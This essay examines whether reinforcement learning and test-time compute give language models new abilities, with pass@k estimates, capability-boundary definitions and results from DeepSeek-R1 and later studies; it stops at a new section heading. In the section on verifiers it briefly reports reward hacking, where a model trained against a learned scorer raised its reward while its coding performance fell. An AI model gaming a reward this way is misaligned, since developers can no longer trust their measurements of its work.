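# Whether Test-Time Compute and Post-Training Can Give AI Models New Capabilities, and How Mathematics Tests the Question

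## How language models are trained, retrained and given more time to answer

Language models get better at hard problems when developers train them further after their initial, general training, and when they can use more computation to answer. Researchers disagree about whether either method gives a model new abilities or only makes it reliable at things it could already do occasionally.

A model might solve a certain problem once in a thousand tries and then, after more training, solve it every time. One can say that the training added nothing, since the model already wrote the correct solution occasionally. One can also say that it added nearly everything, since someone who asked the original model once would almost certainly have got a wrong answer, and someone who asked a thousand times would have had to work out which answer was right. Mathematics is well suited to testing whether training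 adds new capabilities because people can check the answers, date them, and compare them with what human mathematicians did on the same problem.

### Pretraining

A language model is a neural network, a function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in a text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Pretraining sets these numbers by having the network predict each next token in text from web pages, books and code. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every training stage of a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, for which pretraining alone used up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

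The model that comes out of this, before any further training, is the base model. Because it gives a probability to each next token, it also gives one to every whole text. For a question $x$ and an answer made of tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, the probabilities multiply:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t \mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The model answers a question by drawing one answer from this distribution, token by token, so asking again may produce a different answer. The base model's ability to solve a problem is therefore a success rate rather than a plain yes or no, and that rate is almost never exactly zero. Even a program that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce a given 100-token solution once in $10^{500}$ tries on average. The claim that a solution was "already in" the base model therefore means little without a stated number of tries.

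Base models can also learn from worked reasoning before post-training begins. The Olmo team ended pretraining with a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, which included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later training. The Chinese company DeepSeek did not deliberately add such material to the training data for the base model behind its R1 system. But Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) concede in *DeepSeek-R1* that some of the web pages in that data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. An experiment that compares a model before and after further training may therefore start with a model that has already seen a good deal of machine reasoning.

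### Imitation, distillation and reinforcement learning

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Its simplest form is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect questions with good answers and continue next-token prediction on them. The model learns by imitation, so the quality of the examples limits what it can learn. Guo and colleagues add that people who write out a solution tend to omit their checking and second thoughts, so a model that copies them gets no practice in either.

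Distillation trains a model to imitate examples generated by another model, usually a stronger one. DeepSeek used 800,000 samples generated with R1 to train several smaller models. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), solved 28.9% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school competition whose answers are all whole numbers. GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time, solved 9.3%. Few people dispute that distillation can give a model something new, since the examples come from outside it.

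The argument is mostly about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on its own attempts at problems. The model attempts a problem many times, an automatic check marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the attempts that passed. The slightly changed model then repeats the process.

Guo and colleagues ran this loop on a base model with no imitation stage before it. At each step the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. For mathematics, a program gave each attempt 1 or 0 by comparing its final answer with a reference answer, and nothing graded the reasoning. A separate reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning and its answer in separate marked sections. The algorithm raised the probability of attempts that scored above the average of their group of 16 and lowered the probability of those that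 scored below it. After 10,400 steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers had also grown much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" had become five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" had hardly occurred early in training.

If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, their scores all equal the group's average, and the correctness reward gives the algorithm no basis for favoring one attempt over another. For the problem that the base model solves once in a thousand tries, a group of 16 contains a success only about 1.6% of the time, and this run went through its questions fewer than two times on average. If a model improves on a problem it solves that rarely, the improvement must come mostly from practice on easier ones. The same lack of signal can affect other behavior. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a recent open model, reports that the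 model rarely called its tools when it was thinking at length, which left the training with little signal about tool use. The developers settled on a mixture of prompts with thinking switched on and off.

The starting model matters a lot. DeepSeek's early attempts with two models, of 7 and 16 billion parameters, produced no meaningful gains on the AIME, and the gains appeared once the team moved to models of 32 billion parameters and up. But size can't be the whole explanation, and what the model learned in pretraining seems to have mattered too. Guo and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics, which was released in August 2024, before any reasoning model was public. It reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary fine-tuned version.

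Distillation worked better than reinforcement learning for a mid-sized model. The DeepSeek team trained a 32-billion-parameter base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it scored 47.0% on the same exam. A model of the same size and family, trained only to imitate R1's outputs, scored 72.6%.

### Verifiers and Lean

A verifier is any procedure that decides whether an answer or proof is correct. It can be a program that compares two numbers for a competition problem, or a set of tests for code. RLVR works only as well as its verifier, and many tasks have no good one. When DeepSeek used a second neural network to score how helpful answers were, the model learned to get high scores, and its reward kept rising while its performance on programming problems fell. Researchers call this reward hacking.

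Checking only the final answer can miss bad reasoning that reaches the right number. It also doesn't work for proofs, which make up most of what mathematicians do. Guo and colleagues left proofs out of their training data because it was too hard to determine whether they were correct.

Lean, a programming language, offers a way around this. A person or a model writes both a theorem and its proof in Lean, and a computer checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems. The check fails if the proof has a gap, even one that a human referee might miss. A training loop can therefore reward correct proofs automatically, and readers can trust a proof without trusting its author. Lean does not check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, so someone still has to read the theorem and its definitions. It also does not assess whether the result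 is new or interesting.

### More computation at answer time

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering. Its most familiar form is a longer chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. The network does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so a model that must answer immediately can do very little. Writing out steps allows more computation and stores partial results for later steps to use. The model can also return to an earlier step and correct a mistake. Guo and colleagues report that on a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8%. It used under 7,000 tokens on simple problems and over 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7%, although the two models differ in many ways besides the length of their output.

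Another form is to make many attempts in parallel and choose among them, and the gain depends on how the choice is made. A majority vote needs the right answer to be the most common one, so it fails on a problem that a model solves once in a thousand tries, because any error that occurs twice beats the single correct answer. A perfect verifier would pick out the correct answer whenever one appeared, and a thousand attempts would contain at least one about 63% of the time. Voting among 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's score on the 2024 AIME only from 9.3% to 13.4%. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the reasoning model o1, reports that o1 scored 74% on the same exam with one attempt, 83% with a vote among 64, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000.

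Results from a programming contest show how a verifier can raise a model's score. OpenAI tested a version of o1 on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, under the usual limit of 50 submissions per problem. Submitting programs at random would have earned 156 points on average, and a strategy for choosing which programs to submit earned 213. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions, so that programs were selected by the contest's own grader, the same model scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold.

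Once parallel attempts have solved the easier problems, solving each further one often takes exponentially more computation, as *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes, and in practice performance levels off.

Agents are the third form. An agent is a model that can call tools. It writes a request to run a program, search the web or check a proof in Lean, another program carries out the request, and the result is added to the text that the model continues from. Several agents can also divide up a problem. Tool use matters for the dispute because, unlike longer reasoning, it gives the model information that it did not produce. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the results of ten leading agents improved with longer interaction up to a plateau, then often became unstable or got worse. Parallel attempts raised pass@k, the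 chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, but the agents were poor at identifying the correct attempt.

### o1, R1 and the dispute

None of these techniques was new in 2024, but o1 made them central to the field. OpenAI announced the model on September 12, 2024, with two charts, one showing that its accuracy on the AIME rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and the other that it rose steadily with more time spent thinking. The company hid the model's raw chains of thought from users and did not publish its training method.

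DeepSeek published one in January 2025, along with the R1 model itself. Unlike the experiment described above, the final R1's training alternated imitation with reinforcement learning, to make the reasoning readable and the model more useful for ordinary tasks. This training was cheap, costing the equivalent of $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model.

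The paper that introduced R1 contains two readings of its results. Guo and colleagues write of "novel reasoning capabilities" that emerge from reinforcement learning. They also conclude that "pre-trained checkpoints inherently possess substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", which suggests that reinforcement learning drew out potential the model already had. The jump from 15.6% to 77.9% can't settle which reading is right, because the model also learned to write far longer answers during the same run. Some of the gain comes from this extra computation at answer time, and the headline figure doesn't separate that part from the rest.

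Within months, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for the second reading in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They held that RLVR, as researchers then practiced it, made a model more likely to find solutions that its base model could already produce, and that the base model set the limit. When they presented the work at the NeurIPS conference, where it was a runner-up for best paper, they compared language models with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. AlphaGo had trained by playing against itself, and in 2016 it beat a champion with the help of a move that human experts would hardly have considered. Yue and colleagues thought that the openly published methods had probably not produced anything comparable in language models. Other groups soon reported experiments that suggested otherwise.

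Whether post-training and test-time compute add new abilities or only elicit ones a model already has matters to forecasters because it affects what limits progress. The newsletter Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* compares a base model to the chassis and engine that a Formula 1 team brings to the start of the season. The team can make the car much faster over the year, but it is working on the same car. If the two methods only elicit existing abilities, pretraining sets a ceiling, and progress must eventually slow to the pace at which developers can build better base models. If they add abilities, a developer with good verifiers could keep improving its existing base model past that ceiling. Developers are already investing in post-training. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, GPT-5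 very likely used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 and still outperformed it, because OpenAI had put its effort into post-training.

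## What would count as a new capability

A base model's success rate is almost never exactly zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, trace this to the softmax, the network's final operation, which turns its scores into probabilities and leaves every token with a probability above zero. If a capability counted as new only when the base model could not have produced a solution at all, training would therefore add almost nothing.

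A small exception arises when experiments don't sample from the full distribution, as many don't. Yue and colleagues, for instance, kept only the most likely tokens at each step, enough to make up 95% of the probability. A proof that needs a discarded token is impossible under that setting. But anyone can change the setting, so the proof's absence is weak evidence about what the model has learned.

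"Absent" therefore has to mean "too rare to find within some number of tries." A burglar who doesn't know a lock's four-digit code will almost certainly fail to open it in three tries, but can open it by trying all 10,000 codes.

### Counting attempts

The standard measure is pass@k. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and the chance of at least one success is

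$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a $p=0.001$ chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. With $p=0.000001$, that figure falls to about 0.1%, so the problem is practically out of reach, although a million attempts would raise it to 63%.

Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so researchers have to estimate pass@k from a sample. The obvious way is to draw $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones and put $c/n$ into the formula in place of $p$. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's early programming model Codex, show that this estimate is biased. For $k$ above 1 it comes out too low on average. They use a different one:

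$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The numerator is the number of ways to pick $k$ failures from the $n$ recorded attempts, and the denominator is the number of ways to pick any $k$ attempts. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random batch of $k$ contains no success. If a model succeeds once in 200 attempts and $k$ is 100, the estimate is 50%, because a batch of half the attempts has an even chance of including the one success. The obvious method gives 39% for the same case.

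A high pass@k can be useless to someone who can't recognize the right answer. The best version of Codex solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with one attempt at each. With 100 attempts per problem, it wrote at least one program that passed the tests for 77.5% of them. When Chen and colleagues selected one program per problem by highest average token probability, without seeing the test results, the selected program passed for 44.5% of the problems.

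A weak verifier also inflates the number. Answers on the AIME are integers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have $p=0.001$ on every problem. With 1,024 attempts per problem, it would get about 64% of the exam right. To guard against this, Yue and colleagues manually checked the reasoning behind some of the rarest correct answers.

A pass@k figure depends on the sampling settings and the verifier as well as the model. One such setting is temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best at a temperature of 0.2 when it had one attempt and 0.8 when it had 100.

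Finally, the published figure is usually an average over many problems, so two models with the same score can differ in how often they solve each problem. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first problem and never solves the second. Both score 50% with one attempt. With many attempts, the first model approaches 100% and the second stays at 50%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of example to explain how training can raise a model's score at one attempt and lower it at a thousand.

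### Defining the boundary

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, give formal definitions for models that use tools. They add a second budget, $T$, the number of rounds in which the model may call a tool and read the result. Their example is a question about the nationality of a film's director. A model needs one search to find the director and a second to look up that person, and it can't write the second query until it has read the first result. Extra attempts with only one search each don't help much, beyond giving the model more chances to guess the country.

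PASS@$(k,T)$ is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each has at most $T$ rounds. For a model $\pi$ and a problem $q$, Zhai and colleagues define the capability boundary as

$$\mathcal{B}_T(\pi)=\{\,q : \lim_{k\to\infty}\text{PASS@}(k,T)(q,\pi)>0\,\}$$

Training achieves "capability expansion" if at least one problem is inside the trained model's boundary but outside the base model's. It achieves an "efficiency improvement" on a problem inside both boundaries if the trained model is more likely than the base model to solve it in one attempt.

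These definitions fail if one takes the limit literally. As $k$ grows without bound, $1-(1-p)^k$ approaches 1 for every $p$ above zero. The boundary then contains every problem whose answer the model has any chance of writing, which is practically all problems for both the base model and the trained model. Expansion would be impossible by definition, and every gain would count as an efficiency improvement, whatever experiments showed.

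Zhai and colleagues instead gave each model 64 attempts per problem, with up to five rounds of search in each attempt. They conclude that reinforcement learning did expand the boundary on questions that need two dependent searches, and they say the base model could not solve the newly solved problems "at any sampling budget". Sixty-four failures can't show that, because they don't rule out a low success rate. If a model fails $n$ times out of $n$, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is $1-0.05^{1/n}$. For 64 attempts that is 4.6%, and a model with that success rate would almost certainly solve the problem within a few hundred tries. Wu and colleagues used up to 8,192 attempts on mathematics problems, and they calculate a limit of about 0.037% for 8,192 failed attempts.

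Chance can also look like expansion. A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has about a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If two identical copies of that model get 64 attempts each, and one is labeled "base" and the other "trained", there is about a 20% chance that only the "trained" copy will solve the problem.

Wu and colleagues handle this better, because they count changes in both directions. Their term is empirical support, the set of questions on which a model gives at least one verified answer in $n$ attempts, under fixed settings. Comparing two models sorts the questions into four groups:

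- preservation, where both models succeed
- expansion, where only the trained model does
- shrinkage, where only the base model does
- out of support, where neither does

Two identical copies of a model would show about as much expansion as shrinkage, so a clear excess of one over the other is evidence of a real change. In Wu and colleagues' comparisons, shrinkage was larger overall. Empirical support also grows to include nearly everything if the number of attempts, $n$, increases without limit, so any claim about it has to state $n$.

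This measurement rests on a cleaner idea, which Wu and colleagues call accessibility. A question is accessible to a model if the model's success rate on it exceeds some threshold $\epsilon$, say one in a thousand. Unlimited sampling doesn't undermine this definition, because more samples only give a more exact estimate of the success rate. A question that the model solves one time in a million stays below the threshold.

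The useful terms therefore all depend on a stated number of attempts. A model's capability boundary is the set of problems it solves at least once within that number. Sharpening means raising the probability of correct answers that the model could already produce. Expansion means making problems solvable that the base model could not solve in the same number of attempts.

People often treat sharpening and expansion as rival explanations, but a single change can be both. Wu and colleagues analyze an idealized form of training that multiplies the weight of every correct answer by the same factor $w$ and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A success rate of $c$ becomes

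$$\frac{wc}{1-c+wc}$$

This is pure sharpening, because it creates no new answers and keeps the correct answers in the same proportions to one another. But if $c$ is one in a million and $w$ is 100,000, the success rate rises to about 9%. Solving the problem within 1,024 attempts then goes from very unlikely to almost certain, which counts as expansion on any reasonable reading.

Real training can't simply do this, because it has to find a correct answer before it can reward one. The idealized version also never lowers pass@k at any $k$, so when a real model loses problems it used to solve, the cause must be something the idealization leaves out. A likely cause is that a network uses the same weights for every question, so a change that helps with one can hurt another.

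### A proof of 200 steps

Suppose a proof needs 200 steps, and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the model completes the proof with probability $0.9^{200}$, about 7 times in 10 billion. If training raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the probability becomes $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. The proof was out of reach on any realistic budget before training, and is easy to obtain afterward. Yet the model could already do every step with 90% reliability before the training.

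Wang and colleagues think that getting better at the steps of a problem counts as a new capability. In their example, a problem has five steps, and raising the success rate on each from 30% to 70% raises the success rate on the whole problem from about 0.24% to 17%. They argue that training can create the ability to solve whole problems even if it only amplifies the model's existing ability at each step. They call a problem infeasible for a model if the model's success rate is below about 2.3% (roughly the upper limit after 128 failures in a row) and feasible if the rate is at least 12.5%, or one success in eight attempts on average.

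They also made up four algebraic systems with rules the models were unlikely to have met, such as a rule for combining the settings of a three-rotor cipher machine. They trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems with a single operation, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. Of the problems that the starting models had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% became solvable after training, and the trained models solved those 60% of the time on average. Accuracy on whole chains correlated with the product of the accuracies on the separate steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

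This is decent evidence that the multiplication in the 200-step example describes something real, but weaker evidence that the capability is new. A problem with a success rate of 0.24% will be solved at least once in 128 attempts about 27% of the time, and in 1,024 attempts about 92% of the time. So the five-step example counts as expansion with 128 attempts, but mostly as sharpening with 1,024. The 200-step proof supports Wang and colleagues' argument better than their own example does, since no realistic number of attempts would let the base model succeed.

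Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, draw the line elsewhere. They agree that a positive probability is too weak a standard, and replace it with "accessible support", the behaviors that a model can practically produce with finite sampling, search and training. Ordinary sampling finds the behaviors in "basins". Behaviors in "tails" are rare but appear with enough attempts, and Li and Liu count making them common as elicitation, however much the score improves. Behaviors behind "barriers" require the model to get through a series of unlikely intermediate states first, and reaching them is closer to creation.

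The 200-step proof doesn't fit neatly into any of these. Each step is in a basin, but the whole proof is too rare even for the tails. Li and Liu do offer a practical test, which is to ask what changed in how the model generates its attempts. Suppose a perfect checker told the 90% model after each step whether the step was right, and the model could retry. It would then need an average of about 222 tries at single steps to finish the proof. Without the checker, the same model with the same weights would need about 1.4 billion tries at the whole proof. A budget that states only the number of attempts is therefore incomplete, because it leaves out whether the model can save its progress.

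Both calculations assume that a step is either right or wrong. In a real proof, a step can be valid but not help finish the proof, and Lean would still accept it.

### Four meanings

People who argue about new capabilities tend to mean one of four things.

One meaning of "new capability" is that a model can now produce a solution it previously had no chance of producing. This definition fails because a network gives every text a positive probability even before pretraining, when its weights are random. By this standard, even pretraining would add no capabilities, which no one in the dispute believes.

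A new capability can also mean that a model can now reach a solution within a stated budget. Most experiments measure this, and it is close to what users care about. But a model could meet this standard by memorizing one published proof. Suppose the base model failed all 1,024 attempts at a theorem, and the trained model succeeds every time but fails if a constant in the theorem is changed. The trained model has gained the ability to solve one problem and hardly anything else. To detect this, an experiment needs many test problems that were not in the training data.

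The memorized proof suggests a stricter meaning, that the weights now hold a procedure they did not hold before. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) gives a similar definition. It counts a behavior as a capability if performance stays above a baseline across a whole range of questions and prompts, and survives small changes in wording. The memorized proof fails the test of small changes. The paper also separates "latent" capabilities, which prompting or a direct adjustment of the network's internal activity can bring out, from "absent" ones, which need training. This distinction is less firm, because a prompt can contain the procedure itself. If a page of instructions for long division gets a model to divide, it is hard to tell whether the instructions brought out a skill or supplied one. A short hint is better evidence of a latent capability than a textbook chapter is, so this meaning also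 needs a limit on how much help the model gets.

A harder case is a student who can do every step of a proof but has never finished one. After a term of practice, she does. This was always possible, but it has only now become likely. Whether she has learned a new procedure depends on what had been stopping her.

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, uses a method that could help to find out. It measures performance on a task with no help, with correct results supplied for the tasks that come before it, and with false results supplied. Suppose the student reliably writes the next line of a proof when she is given correct earlier lines. Then her trouble was probably slips in those earlier lines, and practice made her more careful. If she stalls even when every earlier line is right, then she couldn't choose what to do next, and learning to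 choose would give her a procedure she didn't have. Saying that someone "can do every step" hides this difference, because it usually means that they can do every step when told which one. The models in the experiment by Wang and colleagues never had to choose, because the expression determined which operations to perform, but choosing is much of the difficulty in mathematical research.

The last meaning is an idea new to the world, which depends on the historical record as well as the model. A model might use a newly acquired procedure to independently work out a theorem that someone had already published in an obscure journal, and the idea would still be old. A base model with no post-training could also stumble on an unknown counterexample on its ten-thousandth attempt, giving mathematicians something new even though nobody had changed the model. Novelty also comes in degrees, and a routine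 calculation that nobody had bothered to do is at the low end. So a famous theorem proved by AI doesn't by itself show that post-training expanded what the model can do. To show that, someone would have to test the base model on the same problem with the same budget.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about words

Some of the disagreement is over what "new capability" means. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what their model could do, and that it did so by shifting probability among strategies the base model already had, "without meaningfully enlarging the underlying strategy set". Li and Liu call such shifts elicitation if the behaviors were already within practical reach. Wang and colleagues say that training amplifies existing skills and call the result a genuinely new capability. All three groups could accept the same measurements and still describe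 them differently.

The answers to other questions don't depend on how we define "new capability". These include whether a base model solves a given problem within 10,000 attempts and whether the trained model fails on problems that the base model could solve. They also include whether a gain carries over to problems unlike those in training, and whether someone had already published an idea.

The most important factual question is whether pretraining sets a ceiling on what a model can do, and calling post-training "sharpening" doesn't settle it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 20-step proof about 12% of the time, which is often enough for training to reward. If that training raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it can complete 200-step proofs at about the same rate, and the next round can train on those. At 99.9%, it can complete 2,000-step proofs. Each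 round only makes more likely something the model could already do occasionally, yet the proofs it can complete become 100 times longer. Real training may stall long before that, because the steps stop improving or because longer proofs need ideas that greater accuracy can't supply.

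## Evidence that reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely

A model that practices on 20-step proofs will reach 200-step proofs only if the practice carries over to problems it almost never solves. Many researchers doubt that it does. Their argument runs as follows:

1. In RLVR, a model learns how to solve a problem from its own correct attempts.
2. If it never produces a correct attempt at a problem during training, that problem teaches it nothing.
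3. So the problems that were out of reach before training stay out of reach.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a network uses the same weights for every problem, so practice on one can help with another. The argument also depends on this carry-over being small, and only experiments can show whether it is.

### Why failed attempts teach nothing

Most open experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1, or a close variant. It turns the reward $r_i$ for each attempt in a group, 1 or 0, into an advantage:

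$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare success. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.)

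If a model solves a problem on 10% of attempts, 57% of groups of eight attempts will contain at least one success. At a success rate of 0.1%, only 0.8% of groups will. In one training run by Yue and colleagues, the model practiced on 2,000 problems for 450 steps, with 128 problems per step and eight attempts at each, or about 230 attempts per problem. If a problem's success rate stayed at 0.1%, the model had only about a one-in-five chance of solving it even once during the whole run.

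Programs have discovered new strategies in Go by trial and error, but Yue and colleagues think language is different because there are far more possible moves. A language model can't start from random play, since random text almost never earns a reward. It depends on pretraining to write anything sensible, and attempts that stray far from what pretraining made likely are mostly nonsense, which training then discourages.

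### More attempts favor the base model

Yue and colleagues tested the conclusion by giving base models and their trained versions many attempts at the same problems. For mathematics, the base models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Other groups had already trained versions of these with reinforcement learning alone. The six benchmarks ranged from grade-school word problems (GSM8K) to the 2024 AIME. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and made between 128 and 1,024 attempts at each problem, depending on the benchmark. Each attempt could be up to 16,384 tokens long, and the temperature was 0.6.

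With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems than their base models. The base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then solved more. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. Two trained models known for strong AIME results began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on that exam, but the base models overtook them when given more attempts. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

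Some of these solutions could be lucky guesses. To check, Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, which left 18. They then read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest of these. The base model had solved seven. The researchers set one ambiguous case aside, and five of the other six had at least one sound derivation. The trained model had solved six, four of them soundly. On the hardest GSM8K problems, the counts were 24 of 25 for the base model and 23 of 25 for the trained one. So the base models can solve some problems that are very hard for them, but five against four is not evidence that they can solve more of these problems than the trained models can.

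Programming is a better test, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. The curves crossed there too. In one stretch of about 50 problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, all but one of which the starting model had also solved. This starting model was already instruction-tuned, so it wasn't a true base model.

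Another possible explanation is that the trained model does worse with many attempts because its answers vary less, and that a higher temperature would fix this. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's. That helped a little, but the base model still did better with many attempts.

Perhaps the training runs were too short. The researchers' own 450-step run suggests that more training of the same sort makes things worse. They tested it on 821 competition problems that were not in the training set:

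| Training steps | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

This is still a short run compared with the 10,400 steps of DeepSeek's experiment. The early losses are also tiny, and although the crossing is common in the paper's data, it doesn't appear everywhere. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model after 150 steps solved 97.2% within 256 attempts, compared with 96.2% for the base model. Models trained with each of the six algorithms tested slightly beat the base model on that measure.

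Yue and colleagues also argue that the reasoning of the trained model was already in the base model. Their evidence is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

$$\text{PPL}=P(y_1,\dots,y_T\mid x)^{-1/T}$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole text of $T$ tokens, so a perplexity of 1 means that it predicted every token with certainty. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, about the same as the base model's own more typical output. This is the weakest part of the paper, because it covers only two AIME problems with 16 solutions each. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so it can hide a crucial token that the base model would almost never produce. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million, that token raises the perplexity of the whole solution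 by only about 1.4%.

A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, meaning it was trained to imitate R1, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. This shows that the method can detect an expansion in what a model can solve, so the crossings after reinforcement learning aren't just an artifact of counting attempts.

### Counting gains and losses

*The Invisible Leash?*, by Wu and colleagues, separately counts the problems that models could solve only after reinforcement learning and those they could solve only before it. The tests covered mathematics, programming, science, logic and factual questions, with up to 8,192 attempts per problem in mathematics. They mainly tested ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose developers had trained it for unusually long and reported that it gained new abilities. Four of those developers also co-wrote the paper, so they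 were testing their own model.

| Trained model | Parameters | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 1 | 1.5 billion | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL, version 2 | 1.5 billion | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason | 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason | 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

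Every model lost more problems than it gained, but kept the great majority of those its starting model could solve. The main benefit was reliability. On a hard set of graph-coloring puzzles, ProRL succeeded on 96% of single attempts, compared with 12% for its starting model, but both solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts. One exception was a set of puzzles on graphs with 20 points each, where the starting model solved only 90% of the puzzles in 4,096 attempts, while ProRL solved all of them within eight.

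The losses get smaller in the larger models. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had 16 gains and 23 losses, and chance alone would produce an imbalance at least this large about a third of the time. The larger models already solve most of the benchmark problems, so they have less to gain or lose. The table is therefore good evidence of shrinkage in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but it provides little evidence about whether a much larger model would show it.

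Lucky guesses are a bigger concern here than in the work of Yue and colleagues. Guessing at random 8,192 times on each AIME problem would almost certainly produce every correct answer. The trained models also give a narrower range of answers, so they get fewer right by luck, and a "lost" problem may be one that the starting model never really solved. Two results suggest that luck doesn't explain all the losses. On the three sets of programming problems, the first version of ProRL gained 16 problems and lost 37. Wu and colleagues also found that ProRL gave a lower probability than the starting model did to stronger models' reasoning on the lost mathematics problems. On the lost AIME 2024 problems, for instance, the perplexity of solutions by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 1.70 to 2.12.

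Graders can also underrate the starting model. It often gave a right answer in a form that the puzzle grader rejected, such as a fraction in the wrong notation, whereas ProRL had learned the format by training on those puzzles. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and made the grader more lenient before they compared the two. Without those changes, gains from learning the format could be mistaken for better reasoning.

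A more serious problem is that several of these "base" models had already been distilled from a model trained with reinforcement learning. ProRL, AceReason and Skywork-OR1 all started from models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. If reinforcement learning gave R1 new capabilities, distillation passed some of them on to the starting models before the experiments began. Finding that further reinforcement learning adds little to a small distilled model therefore doesn't show that it added little to R1.

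One experiment by Wu and colleagues avoids most of this problem. They took Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which DeepSeek had not distilled, and trained one copy with a variant of GRPO and another by imitation, using the same data set. On Minerva, the reinforcement-learning copy did better than the imitation copy with a single attempt (40.8% against 36.0%) but worse with 256 attempts (55.1% against 66.9%). Compared with the base model, reinforcement learning gained 12 Minerva problems and lost 34, while imitation gained 28 and lost 18. But on the small 2024 and 2025 AIME sets, reinforcement learning did slightly better than the base model.

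They also followed another training run from start to finish. On a set of olympiad problems, the share solved within 256 attempts fell from 88.0% to 79.7% over 300 steps. On Minerva and the 2025 AIME, the model briefly did better than at the start of training, but ended up doing worse. Testing only the final model would have missed those gains, and stopping early might have led researchers to conclude that training had expanded the range of problems the model could solve.

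### Problems that base models fail

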